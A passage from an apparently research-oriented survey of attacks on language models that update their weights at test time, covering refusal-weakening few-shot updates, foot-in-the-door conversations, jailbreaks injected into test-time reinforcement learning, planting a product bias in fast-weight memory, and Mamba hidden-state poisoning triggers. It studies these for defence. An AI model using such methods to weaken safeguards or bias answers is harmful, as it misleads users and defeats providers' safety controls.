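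*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used short answers to everyday questions, such as temperature conversions, which are more natural than number sequences. The researchers instructed the teacher model to be concise and to admire a certain person, country or religion, then filtered out any answer that hinted at the admiration. Student models from other families still acquired the admiration. After two training passes over 20,000 answers written by Gemma-3, Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 96% of tests, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 74%. Models trained on a neutral teacher's answers never named him.

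This data comes closest to the strictest meaning of innocuous. The attack still worked after a model with exact knowledge of its method filtered the data, and after another model paraphrased every answer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that paraphrasing destroyed the effect with earlier subliminal data. Together, these results suggest that the answers used by Draganov and colleagues carried something in their meaning or tone that was too faint to detect in any one of them. Brellin's maker would find this more useful than weaker refusals, since admiration for a product is a similar kind of trait. But the effect builds up over thousands of answers, and it depended on their share of the training data.

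Selecting from text that nobody wrote for this purpose can have a similar effect. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers started with a public collection of 740,000 pairs of better and worse answers and picked 25,000 pairs that a small model ranked differently when instructed to be flattering or misaligned. Training on these pairs made several other models more flattering or misaligned than training on random pairs did.

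### From fine-tuning to a handful of steps

All these results come from fine-tuning, most of them with far more training than a test-time update provides. The closest to a test-time update is a side experiment by He and colleagues. Their usual run made five passes over 100 examples in batches of 20, or 25 steps, and in this comparison the resulting model gave harmful answers to 54.8% of requests. After a single pass, or five steps, the rate was already 48.8%, compared with 7.3% for the lowest-ranked examples, so most of the damage came early. If the examples averaged 100 tokens, all of them would fit into a 10,000-token input, and the long-context system built by Tandon and colleagues would take about ten steps on it.

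He and colleagues give no margin of error for these figures, and they trained every weight of a model released in 2023. Their examples were questions with answers, and the loss counted only the answers. A model refuses at the start of its reply to a user, so training on answers directly targets the part of the output where refusals occur. A web page full of lists contains no user and no reply, so training on it as plain text might leave refusals almost unchanged, even if the same lists would weaken them when used as answers in a chat.

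Test-time training on supplied examples doesn't have this problem, because the model trains on pairs of questions and answers there too. The obvious experiment, which none of these studies ran, is to repeat Antonelli and colleagues' few-shot attack with harmless lists, or with Wang and colleagues' reworded requests, in place of the harmful pairs. Wang and colleagues did compare weight changes after 25 steps. Over all the entries they examined, the cosine with the change caused by one set of harmful examples was 0.14 for the reworded data and 0.11 for the same requests in their original wording. On the 5% of entries where the reworded and original data differed most, the cosine was 0.13 for the reworded data and 0.04 for the original. This is weak evidence that the reworded and harmful data move the weights in a shared direction, and it doesn't show how the model behaved after 25 steps.

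Short updates might suit some attacks better than long ones because they could end before the model recovers. When Wang and colleagues put alarming words at the end of each request, Llama-3.2-3B became more compliant early in training and then largely recovered, presumably once it had learned the shortcut.

Even randomly chosen harmless data can weaken safety training. Fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples made Gemma-7B answer 34.2% of harmful requests, and fine-tuning on 100 random school maths problems made Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 41.0%. If a few steps of test-time training have a similar effect, a user who supplies a page of solved homework could unintentionally weaken a model's refusals, and an attacker would hardly need to craft anything.

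## Measured attacks on test-time training, compared with prompts alone

The first attacks to show that crafted inputs can misdirect test-time updates targeted image classifiers that adapt to each batch of pictures before labelling it. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), Wu, Jia and colleagues replaced 5% of a batch with malicious pictures. On ImageNet-C, a collection of degraded photos, this made the classifier give an untouched picture in the same batch a wrong label of the attacker's choice more than 92% of the time. Most of their experiments exploited averages that the network computes over the batch and ignored the gradient step. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023), Cong, He and colleagues cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83% with ten crafted samples. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024)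 argued that earlier tests gave attackers unrealistic advantages, such as access to weights that change constantly during adaptation. This objection applies more to Wu and colleagues, whose attacker knew the weights and could see the rest of the batch, than to Cong and colleagues, whose attacker built the samples on a substitute model. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes a narrower attack that changes the label of one chosen picture and leaves the other predictions looking normal.

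### Three ways to weaken refusals

The most detailed measurements on language models come from Antonelli and colleagues. They tested seven open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, on 50 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection. For each request, they updated the model, generated ten answers and restored the original weights. Another model, Llama3 70B, judged whether each answer was harmful.

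The two reported measures are the attack success rate (ASR), the share of all answers that were harmful, and ASR@10, the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in ten tries. ASR@10 is the stricter test of a model's safety, since a user can ask again.

In the mildest of the three attacks, the model trains only on the harmful request, in its ordinary wording. The few-shot attack uses five other harmful requests, each with the first 10 to 20 tokens of a compliant reply, and the third attack uses the opening of a compliant reply to the request itself. These are the averages with LoRA:

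| Adaptation text | ASR | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| The request itself | 8.0% | 17.1% |
| Five other requests with compliant openings | 74.9% | 95.1% |
| A compliant opening to the request | 74.0% | 93.4% |

The researchers tried 1, 2, 5 and 10 training steps, and the averages use whichever number worked best for each model. This selection affects the plain request most. When every model gets the same number of steps, the plain request's average ASR@10 is 12.9% after one step, 9.7% after two, 7.4% after five and 5.7% after ten. An attacker who can't choose the number of steps should therefore expect less than 17%.

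The plain request also affected the models very differently. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 2% to 38% after one step but fell to 4% after five. Gemma 7B never exceeded its original 10%. The two largest models hardly changed. Llama3 70B rose from 4% to at most 8%, or two more requests out of 50, and Qwen3 32B never exceeded its original 2%. Antonelli and colleagues hadn't tuned the training settings for these two models. They had tuned the others' settings on the third attack, so better settings might make the plain request more effective.

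Results were even less stable on a second set of 48 requests, about dangerous weapons and drugs. One step on the plain request raised Qwen3 8B's ASR@10 from 18.8% to 85.4%, but after five steps it was zero. Longer training on a request may teach a model to repeat it, which counted as a failed attack. The models' average ASR@10 was 52.1% at the best number of steps, but it was already about 30% before any update because the two Qwen2.5 models answered most of the requests.

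The few-shot attack was much more reliable. Average ASR@10 was 42.9% after one step, 74.9% after two and 94.9% after five. The largest models needed more training than most of the others. Llama3 70B went from 10% after one step to 94% after five, and Qwen3 32B went from 0% to 78%. A single example was often enough. After five steps on one example, Llama3 8B reached 98%, the same as with five examples, but Gemma 7B reached 48%, compared with 94% with five examples.

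The examples didn't have to involve the same kind of harm as the final request. The researchers sorted the requests into crime, cyberattacks, harassment, misinformation and violence, trained on examples from one category and tested on every category. Averaged over four models, almost all combinations exceeded 85%. The models seem to have learned to comply in general, which is a much less targeted change than planting one chosen answer.

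Refusals of harmless requests did not always fall, although greater compliance should reduce them and Antonelli and colleagues report a consistent drop. In their results, Qwen3 8B refused under 1% of harmless requests after five steps on the few-shot examples, down from 12.8%, but Llama3 8B refused 57.8% after five steps with LoRA, up from 30.0%. Perhaps the judge misclassified some broken answers as refusals.

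### Broken answers and a rented model

Training several times on one short text can damage a model's output. A typical broken answer starts with a sentence promising help and repeats it up to the length limit. It contains nothing harmful, but an automatic judge may count the attack as a success because of the promise.

Antonelli and colleagues added 50 broken answers to 300 answers that people had labelled. The judge classified all 50 as harmful, so its accuracy fell from 91% to 78%. Simple rules for detecting repetition and similar faults caught 45 of them. A second model, which checked only whether an answer had real content, caught all 50. The success rates above count only answers that passed the second model's check and that the judge classified as harmful.

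Antonelli and colleagues write on their project page that standard judges can overestimate the success rate by up to 13 percentage points. That figure is the drop in accuracy on the mixed collection, so it depends on how many broken answers the researchers added. It doesn't measure how many of the apparent successes in the attacks were false.

They also ran the attacks through the Tinker fine-tuning service, on Qwen3 8B and on GPT-OSS 120B, an open model with about 120 billion weights. The attacks failed with fewer than five steps. The table gives ASR@10 for longer updates:

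| Adaptation text | Qwen3 8B, 5 steps | Qwen3 8B, 10 steps | GPT-OSS 120B, 5 steps | GPT-OSS 120B, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request itself | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Five examples | 56% | 2% | 86% | 100% |
| A compliant opening | 86% | 100% | 88% | 98% |

An attack cost less than two dollars. Size alone evidently doesn't protect a model. But more training can also ruin an attack, as the drop from 56% to 2% for Qwen3 8B shows. The researchers reused settings from their local experiments, which may not have suited the service.

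### The same examples without an update

To separate the effect of the weight change from the effect of the examples as text, Antonelli and colleagues put the same five examples in the prompt as earlier conversation turns, without updating the weights. Average ASR@10 was 10.9%, compared with 94.9% when the models trained on the examples for five steps and then saw only the request. With the examples in the prompt, five of the seven models produced no harmful answers, while Gemma 7B reached 42% and Qwen2.5 1.5B reached 34%.

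The update's advantage over a prompt alone depends on how long the model trains. After one LoRA step, the attack succeeded 24% of the time on Gemma 7B, where the same examples worked better as a prompt. On three other models, it succeeded 10% of the time or less. A service that takes one step could be much safer than one that takes five, at least at the settings tested.

The gap between 10.9% and 94.9% also makes the advantage of updates over prompts in general look larger than it is. Attackers have better prompting methods than showing a model these examples. The researchers hadn't chosen the examples for their effect as a prompt, and each sample reply stops before giving any harmful details.

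Antonelli and colleagues tested one of these attacks on Llama3 8B. The attack, from earlier work by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, wraps the request in a template of instructions and adds a suffix, a string of tokens that a random search found to make compliance more likely. Without any weight update, ASR@10 was 2% for the plain request, 0% with the template and 68% with both template and suffix.

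After one step on the five examples, the full prompt attack reached 72%, up from 68%, while the plain request and the template alone stayed at 4% or less. That rise is two more requests out of 50, which could easily be chance. Reliably telling 68% from 72% would take about 2,000 requests in each condition, or fewer if both used the same requests. Nearly all the measured success after one step therefore came from the prompt. After five steps, every version was close to 100%, so the update was enough without the prompt attack.

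Prompts alone can succeed against this model more than 68% of the time. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) tested ready-made prompts from Andriushchenko and colleagues, tuned specifically against Llama3 8B. These produced harmful answers 90% of the time before any update, so an update could add at most 10 percentage points. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the 90% isn't directly comparable with the 68%.

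The 95% figure also applies to a user who gives the service openly harmful examples, so it is weak evidence of what a stranger could achieve with an ordinary-looking page.

### The same conversation with and without updates

Feng and colleagues made a more even comparison, because they started with text designed to work as a prompt. Their 100 attacks use an existing prompt attack called foot-in-the-door. Each is a conversation of twelve messages that begins with a harmless request and moves in small steps towards a harmful one. The simulated chat service takes one training step on each of the first eleven messages, keeps the changes until the chat ends, and answers the final request without training on it first.

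For comparison, the researchers sent the same messages to the same model with updates turned off. The table shows the success rate for one answer, made by always choosing the most likely token, and for ten random tries:

| Model | One answer, no updates | One answer, updates | ASR@10, no updates | ASR@10, updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
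| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

Weight updates raised the attack success rate by an average of 13 percentage points with one answer and 22.25 points with ten tries. This is a substantial increase over the prompt attack alone, which already worked fairly well on two of the models.

Some of it came indirectly, through the model's earlier replies. A model that becomes slightly more compliant after the fourth message may write a more compliant fifth reply, and that reply then becomes part of the context for everything that follows. To separate the two effects, Feng and colleagues saved the conversations and the weights from both versions and recombined them on Qwen3-8B, with a slightly different update setting. Each cell below gives the success rate for one answer, then ASR@10:

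| Conversation in the prompt | Original weights | Updated weights |
|---|---|---|
| From the version without updates | 59% / 67% | 66% / 71% |
| From the version with updates | 60% / 80% | 73% / 85% |
| None, only the final request | 1% / 5% | 8% / 35% |

The updated weights add 4 to 13 points when the conversation stays the same. Giving the original model the conversation from the updated model raises ASR@10 from 67% to 80%. The altered replies could therefore account for more than half of the 18-point rise in ASR@10, from 67% to 85%, although the two effects overlap and can't be separated exactly.

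The bottom row shows the opposite of what Antonelli and colleagues found, which was that five examples had little effect as a prompt and a large effect as training data. Feng and colleagues' conversation had most of its effect as a prompt, and training on it without showing it to the model led to a harmful single answer only 8% of the time. The most likely reason is the difference in training text. Antonelli and colleagues trained their models on the beginnings of compliant replies, which directly teach compliance, while Feng and colleagues trained theirs only on the user's messages, which had been written to work in a conversation.

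The controls show that most of the gain depended on which text the model trained on. They kept the harmful conversation in the prompt but trained the model on different text after each reply: harmless questions on the same topic, harmful questions on another topic, or ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection. With any of these, the success rate for one answer was within 8 points of the rate without updates, and ASR@10 was within 11. This was a useful check because even harmless fine-tuning data can easily weaken refusals.

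The change was also narrow. With no conversation in the prompt, the updated model gave harmful answers to 8% of the requests the attacker had targeted, but to only 2.1% of the others. The few-shot examples, by contrast, had weakened refusals across all kinds of harm.

Message order mattered more to the prompt's effect than to the update's. Shuffling the first eleven messages lowered success with and without updates, but updates still added 16 to 26 points to ASR@10. When the attack consisted of sending the final request twelve times, updates helped on only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, where they raised ASR@10 from 4% to 26%.

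Feng and colleagues also tried two prompt attacks that keep openly harmful requests out of the training text. One asks for something harmless, has the model carry its answer over to other harmless subjects, and switches to the harmful subject only in the final message. Updates changed ASR@10 by between −16 and +4 points, depending on the model. The other leads up to the harmful request through apparently innocent questions. With this attack, updates made a difference of at most 2.5 points. These results are discouraging for attackers who disguise their text, but they don't rule out an attack that uses text chosen for its gradient.

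### When the model rewards its own answers

Under test-time reinforcement learning, an attacker can influence the update only through the answers the model writes. Khattar and colleagues tested a version that samples 64 answers to a question and rewards those that match the most common result.

The researchers used five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and a set of competition maths problems called AMC. For every 100 maths problems, they added 60 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get a model to answer harmful requests. After 250 training steps, they measured the attack success rate on other prompts from the same jailbreak collection. They repeated this with three collections, for a total of 15 combinations of model and collection.

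The models became safer in 13 of the 15 cases. On one collection, for example, Qwen2.5 1.5B gave harmful answers 36% of the time before training and 2% after. The only increase in harmful answers was from 82% to 94%, for the same model on the prompts tuned against Llama3 8B. Khattar and colleagues conclude that this kind of training amplifies whatever a model already tends to do. Their results only partly support this, since Qwen2.5 0.5B fell from 74% to 0% on the tuned prompts.

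They also give a more specific explanation, which fits better. The software takes the last token of each answer as its result, which suits maths problems that end in a number. Refusals often end in the same stock phrase, so they count as matching and are rewarded. Harmful answers end in many different ways and seldom form a majority.

The injected prompts also made the models worse at maths. Ordinary test-time reinforcement learning raised Llama3 8B's accuracy from 6.5% to 14.0%, but mixing in the tuned jailbreak prompts reduced it to zero. An attacker who only wants to spoil a service's answers may therefore succeed even if the attack also makes the model safer.

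Harmless prompts reduced safety more than most of the harmful ones did. When the researchers replaced the jailbreak prompts with 50 ordinary instructions from the UltraFeedback collection, harmful answers on one test became more common in all five models. The increases ranged from 2 points for Llama3 8B to 16 points for Llama3.2 3B. Training on maths problems alone had lowered the rate of harmful answers on the same test by at most 3 points or left it unchanged. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the models were learning to follow instructions more readily, including harmful ones.

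They then designed an attack around the majority vote. Each prompt, called HarmInject, contains a harmful request followed by a maths problem, and tells the model to answer both. Compliant answers then end in a number, so many of them can agree and earn a reward. In an earlier workshop version, Khattar, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) report that the share of harmful answers from Qwen2.5 1.5B on new jailbreak prompts rose from 23% to nearly 35%. The model's maths accuracy after training was 19.1%, compared with 37.7% without the attack.

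Llama3 8B changed more. When the researchers built its HarmInject prompts from the tuned collection and tested the model on a different collection of jailbreaks that had almost never worked, harmful answers rose from about 1% to 45%. When they built the prompts from the less effective jailbreaks instead, harmful answers increased for about 100 steps and then returned to their usual level. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, prompts built from the tuned collection didn't increase harmful answers.

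The researchers tested the same kind of prompt before and after training, so the rise to 45% is good evidence that the update itself weakened Llama3 8B. But the attacker wrote part of every prompt in a run of 250 steps, far more influence than one web page would have. Since the attack's prompts already worked without any update, someone who wants a single harmful answer has no reason to train the model first. The attack would make more sense on a service that carries its updates over to other users, whose requests might then get harmful answers without any special prompt.

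### A fairer comparison

None of these experiments on language models searched for text that would produce a particular gradient. The results therefore measure how well prompt attacks and openly harmful examples work as training data. They do not show what text designed to produce a specific weight update could do.

The closest work since then is *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (October 2026). Its method averages the gradients of a set of harmful examples and optimises training samples by comparing their gradients with that average. It computes each gradient over the whole sample, including the question, much as test-time training on a page would. However, the models then train on the samples in ordinary fine-tuning, for five full passes. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that optimises a readable text for its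 gradient and then uses it in a test-time update on a language model.

Such an experiment should cross the type of text with the presence or absence of an update. Suppose that Brellin's maker tries three pages. One is a plain page about coffee machines. A second looks similar, but a program has optimised its gradient. The third is the best page the maker can write as a prompt attack. These invented figures show how often the model recommends Brellin:

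| Page | No update | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Plain page | 2% | 5% |
| Page optimised for its gradient | 6% | 25% |
| Best prompt attack | 40% | 44% |

The update adds 19 points for the optimised page and 3 for the plain page, so about 16 points come from the optimisation. This would show that the technique works, but the maker would still publish the third page, which does better with or without an update.

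A provider deciding whether to turn on test-time training should compare the most successful attack with updates to the most successful attack without them. In the example, those attacks succeed 44% and 40% of the time, so updates add only 4 points of risk, even though they raise the optimised page's success rate by 19 points. If the optimised page reached 70% with an update, the added risk would be 30 points.

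The comparison is fair only if the optimised page and the prompt attack are the same length, pass the same readers and filters, and get the same amount of computation for the search. Researchers should also test both on wordings of the question that the search didn't use, because the update might only teach the model to respond to one exact sentence.

A laboratory can also put one page in the prompt and train on another, which an attacker usually can't do. If the plain page is in the prompt and the model trains on the optimised page, any increase in effect over training on the plain page must come through the weights. Swapping the two pages measures the optimised page's effect as a prompt. Feng and colleagues' substitutions already follow this approach, but with a conversation written as a prompt attack. That conversation would need to be replaced with text optimised for its gradient.

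### Do updates add much risk?

Antonelli and colleagues argue that test-time training gives attackers a new way to control models, because safety testing usually assumes that the weights stay fixed. In their comparison, five models gave no harmful answers when the attack examples were in the prompt, but complied with most of the harmful requests after a few steps of training on the same examples, so testing only the original weights would have missed the problem.

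Weight updates could also make a model more vulnerable to prompts written by someone else. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) tested whether agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as sending messages, follow instructions hidden in the material they handle. In one messaging task, an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B rejected every hidden instruction before reinforcement learning on ordinary user feedback, and followed 77.5% of them afterward. Nobody had to craft the feedback, so the attacker needed only a prompt. An assessment that counts each attack as either a prompt attack or a weight attack would miss cases like this, where an ordinary update makes a prompt attack more effective.

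There is also a strong case that prompts alone are enough, at least against the models in these experiments. Tuned prompts succeeded against Llama3 8B 90% of the time with its weights unchanged, and the foot-in-the-door conversations got a harmful single answer from Qwen3-8B 59% of the time. An attacker who relies only on prompts doesn't need to know whether the service trains on the input, how many steps it takes or which layers it updates. The attacks that gained most from updates also used openly harmful text. When Feng and colleagues kept such text out of the updates, most of the advantage disappeared.

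The evidence supports the view that test-time training increases the risk of users getting around refusals. The increase is large where the service trains on compliant replies and smaller where it trains only on the user's messages. For a stranger who writes an ordinary-looking page, no advantage over a prompt has been measured so far. That may be because nobody has run the necessary experiment, but a sensible attacker today would choose the prompt attack.

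That choice could change as developers make models more resistant to prompt attacks. In Feng and colleagues' test, updates more than doubled ASR@10 for the two models that resisted the conversations best, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The two weaker models had less room to get worse. An update can also keep working after its text is removed from the prompt, which a prompt attack can't do. With the whole conversation removed, the updated weights raised Qwen3-8B's ASR@10 from 5% to 35%.

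## Models that store what they read in their weights

In the attacks measured so far, the models could read their prompts without updating any weights, so researchers could switch the update off to measure its effect. In some newer designs, the model reads by updating its weights. Each passage changes the fast weights, which serve as working memory, and the model later uses them to recall the passage.

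### The simplest update rule

A basic fast-weight layer turns each token into a key k and a value v, two lists of numbers. The value is the content to store, and the key determines which later lookups will retrieve it. The memory is a matrix W, which returns Wk for the key k. A gradient step on the squared error ½|Wk − v|² moves this result towards v:

W ← W − η(Wk − v)kᵀ

Researchers call this the delta rule. To look something up later, the layer computes a query q from the current token and reads Wq. The step has changed that reading by

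η(v − Wk)(k · q)

The factor v − Wk is the memory's error on the passage, and k · q measures how closely the query resembles the key. So a passage changes the answers to queries that resemble its key.

Suppose that keys have two numbers, and that the two numbers in a value stand for "Brellin" and "vinegar" as ways to remove limescale. W has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). A question about coffee machines has the query (1, 0), for which the memory returns (0, 1), meaning vinegar. The model then reads a page that recommends Brellin for kettles, with k = (0.8, 0.6) and v = (1, 0). The memory's error on this page is (1, −0.8), and η is 0.5:

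| Query | k · q | Before the page | After one reading | After two readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettles (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | (0, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.75, 0.2) |
| Coffee machines (1, 0) | 0.8 | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.68) | (0.6, 0.52) |
| Unrelated topic (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | (0, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) | (0, −0.6) |

After two readings, the memory's output also favours Brellin for coffee machines, although they don't appear on the page. The unrelated query is at right angles to the key, so the readings don't change its result.

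Real keys have many more numbers, so two random keys are nearly at right angles, which limits accidental interference but doesn't remove it. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) explains that all the stored associations share the entries of one matrix, so adding one disturbs the results for any key that isn't at right angles to its own. An attacker with the model's weights can compute the key and value of any candidate text and look for a page whose keys resemble the target question's queries.

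### Four designs

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) replaces the matrix with a small neural network, M. The long-context system TTT-E2E (Tandon et al., December 2025) has no separate memory and trains part of the language model itself. Two designs from 2026 reuse a matrix that standard models already contain: In-Place TTT (Feng et al., ByteDance and Peking University) and the next-token-prediction method TTT-NTP (Ouyang et al.).

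| Design | Weights that change | Loss | How often | What fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titans | A small memory network | Squared error between M(k) and v | Every token, in parallel chunks | Everything, at a rate computed from the text |
| TTT-E2E | MLP layers in the last quarter of the model | Next-token loss | About every 1,000 tokens | Exact details, though there is no built-in decay |
| In-Place TTT | The last matrix of chosen MLP blocks | Negative inner product of Wk and a blend of upcoming tokens | Every 512 to 1,024 tokens | Nothing by design before the reset |
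| TTT-NTP | The same matrix | Squared error against the layer's own state at the next token | Once per prompt, before the answer | Nothing by design before the reset |

Titans adds momentum and forgetting to the delta rule. At token t it computes

S_t = η_t S_(t−1) − θ_t ∇ℓ

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_(t−1) + S_t

where ℓ is the squared error. θ_t sets how strongly the new token counts, η_t how much of the recent updates carries over, and α_t how much of the memory to erase. At α_t = 1 the memory loses everything it held. Because of the carry-over, a surprising sentence keeps changing the memory for some time after the model has read it. If η_t stays at 0.9, its total effect is ten times its immediate one, leaving erasure aside.

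The model computes all three settings from the text, so a page could in principle influence how much the memory forgets as well as what it stores. The rest of the model must also be able to use the memory. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, found that updating the memory alone did not produce meaningful learning at test time when the rest of the model was frozen.

TTT-E2E attends only to about the most recent 8,000 tokens, so older text can influence the answer mainly through the weights. Tandon and colleagues tested this by hiding a pass-key in unrelated text. The model always found it in 8,000 tokens of text, but only 6% of the time in 128,000 tokens, compared with 99% for full attention. The attention window covers about 6% of the longer text, and a model with the same window but no weight updates scored 7%. The updates therefore seem to have preserved nothing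 of the pass-key.

The weights did preserve some information, because TTT-E2E predicted ordinary text slightly better than full attention throughout the 128,000 tokens. They appear to retain general features of a text and lose arbitrary strings, so they would probably lose a single mention of "Brellin" but might retain a consistent slant across a long page.

The loss used by In-Place TTT leads to a simpler update than the delta rule:

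W ← W + ηvkᵀ

This adds the new association regardless of what the memory already returns for k. Feng and colleagues proved that, under idealised assumptions, such an update raises the score of a word v* when the word that came before it earlier in the text appears again, while barely changing other words' scores. A page that keeps putting "Brellin" after "descaler" would make "Brellin" more likely after the next "descaler". Attention can also learn to copy such pairs, and In-Place TTT keeps the model's attention, so it isn't clear how much the update would add.

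TTT-NTP uses the additive rule during training, but when it answers a prompt it solves for the best change, ΔW, in one go. With the keys as the columns of X and the targets as the columns of Y, it minimises

|Y − (W + ΔW)X|² + λ|ΔW|²

where λ penalises large changes. All the tokens compete in a single fit, so a crafted passage has to outweigh the rest. For efficiency, Ouyang and colleagues fit at most the last 8,192 tokens of the prompt. A page that comes earlier can affect the update only through the traces that attention carries into later tokens.

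These test-time training models are fairly small, with at most 14 billion weights. Larger systems already include simpler, related layers. Tandon and colleagues point out that if the memory is a plain matrix, the update becomes DeltaNet, an existing recurrent layer. They also cite two large-scale tests of related layers, Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) treats a recurrent layer's internal state as the parameter that test-time training adapts. Calling this state "weights" rather than "activations" is partly a matter of convention.

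### When the prompt is the update

The comparison with and without updates doesn't work for the version of Titans without attention, because the model would retain nothing of the page with updates switched off. Brellin's maker also wouldn't have to choose between a prompt attack and a weight attack, because even a plain instruction to recommend the powder would work through the fast weights.

The other designs are intermediate cases. In-Place TTT and TTT-NTP keep full attention, so researchers can switch off the updates and repeat the test. This comparison is useful in TTT-E2E mainly for text that is still inside the attention window.

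When prompting a model and updating its weights are the same operation, an update counts as an added risk if its effect outlasts the text, reaches later sessions or other users, or escapes a filter that checks only the visible context. Researchers can also compare architectures by training a fast-weight model and a standard transformer on the same data and attacking both.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

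Standard transformers with frozen weights can also learn from examples in a prompt, and one theory is that they do so through a hidden form of gradient descent. If that were literally true, every prompt attack would also be a kind of attack on the weights.

The theory starts from a simple model that predicts w · x. Suppose it takes one gradient step on the squared error over examples (x_i, y_i). Its prediction for a new x changes by

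η Σ (y_i − w · x_i)(x_i · x)

Linear attention, a simplified attention layer, computes a sum of values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. If the values are the errors y_i − w · x_i and the keys are the inputs x_i, the layer produces this same sum, up to the factor η, without changing any weights. Its formula has the same form as the delta rule's.

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, presents a construction of this kind and reports similar behaviour in transformers trained on such tasks. The paper hypothesises that language models learn from prompts through similar mechanisms. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises later proofs, including one in which each additional attention layer performs one more gradient step.

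In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected that this evidence came from models trained specifically to learn from examples, and from hand-built weights unlike those of real language models. They compared prompting with actual gradient descent on LLaMa-7B, a model trained on natural text. The two methods differed in how much the order of the examples mattered and in how they changed the model's output probabilities.

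Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found an equivalence that doesn't depend on gradient descent. Let a be the output of an attention layer without a certain passage, and a + δ its output with the passage. The next layer multiplies this output by a weight matrix W. The passage then has exactly the same effect on that layer as the weight change

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / |a|²

because (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ). *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to any token and any block of a more realistic transformer.

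This is an identity, so it holds for any prompt, including nonsense. But the computer never calculates ΔW. Since a and δ depend on the query, each query has its own ΔW. Dherin and colleagues also write the successive changes as gradient steps, but acknowledge that any sequence of additive changes can be written this way.

The theory establishes that a prompt can have the same effect on a given answer as some weight change. It doesn't imply that training on a text has the same effect as reading it, and the experiments with harmful examples found large differences in both directions. The implied weight change also disappears with the text, whereas a real one can remain and affect other queries.

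In *When Thoughts Become Memory*, Chlon and Huang (2026) compare reading a text with training on it by measuring how many bits each saves when the model predicts later material. If the text fits in the context window, training can save no more extra bits than the model failed to extract by reading. For GPT-2, they estimate this shortfall at 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token or more. The limit is an average for truthful prediction, so it doesn't cap what an attacker can achieve with a false answer. Still, it suggests that updates matter most where a model makes poor use of its prompt.

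### Hidden-state poisoning in Mamba

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct attack on Titans, on other test-time training layers or on the related DeltaNet and RWKV models. The closest experiment targets Mamba, a recurrent model that compresses everything it reads into a hidden state of fixed size. For each new token x_t, Mamba updates this state by

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

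The factor A_t determines how much of the old state survives, and Mamba computes both A_t and B_t from the token. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) looked for short phrases that make A_t small for several tokens in a row. If each token keeps 30% of the state, six tokens leave less than 0.1% of the original. The phrase then fills the state with its own content.

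The main test used abstracts of scientific papers. The model read one abstract, a trigger phrase and six unrelated abstracts, then answered true-or-false questions about the first abstract. The score is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. Seven triggers, written in ordinary language and without access to the model's weights, lowered the average score of a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights from 0.24 to 0.09.

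That is a 62% drop, but the model was weak to begin with. Its raw accuracy fell from about 62% to 55%, and guessing would give 50%. Five of the seven triggers had a statistically significant effect.

The triggers imitate known prompt attacks, so the model might have lost accuracy because it was following an instruction to forget. Le Mercier and colleagues tested this with two nearly identical phrases. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points when the phrase stated that the information had been deleted and by 5.4 points when it stated that the information had been kept, so following an instruction explains only part of the loss.

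Pythia, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data, did not get worse on average, but it was already performing close to chance and had little room to get worse. SmolLM3, a stronger transformer, stayed at or above 0.98 with every trigger. Unlike the Mamba model, however, SmolLM3 had received instruction training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

Attention seems to protect against the ordinary-language triggers. Jamba-1.7-Mini, a 52-billion-weight model that combines Mamba and attention layers, scored at least 0.99 with each of them. An optimised trigger reduced its score to zero, but that trigger contained a special end-of-text marker and also reduced Pythia's score to zero, so the result is poor evidence of a weakness specific to Mamba.

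Jamba did become more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a text contains instructions meant to hijack the model. Adding similar phrases before the instructions raised the attack's success rate from 49% to 74%. For a Llama model with eight billion weights, the rate rose from 40% to 51%. A Llama model with 70 billion weights became less vulnerable, apparently because one of the added instructions backfired.

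All of this concerns erasing information, which is easier than storing a chosen answer, but erasure could still help an attacker. Brellin's maker might try to make a model forget an instruction not to recommend brands, or a critical review it had read just before the maker's page.

### Attacks that persist in the attention cache

A transformer with frozen weights also stores information about what it reads. Its KV cache holds the keys and values that its attention layers compute for every token, so the model doesn't have to recompute them. The entries for each token depend on the earlier tokens it attended to. Chlon and Huang note that if a service hides a passage from the model but keeps the rest of the cache, the later entries still contain information from that passage.

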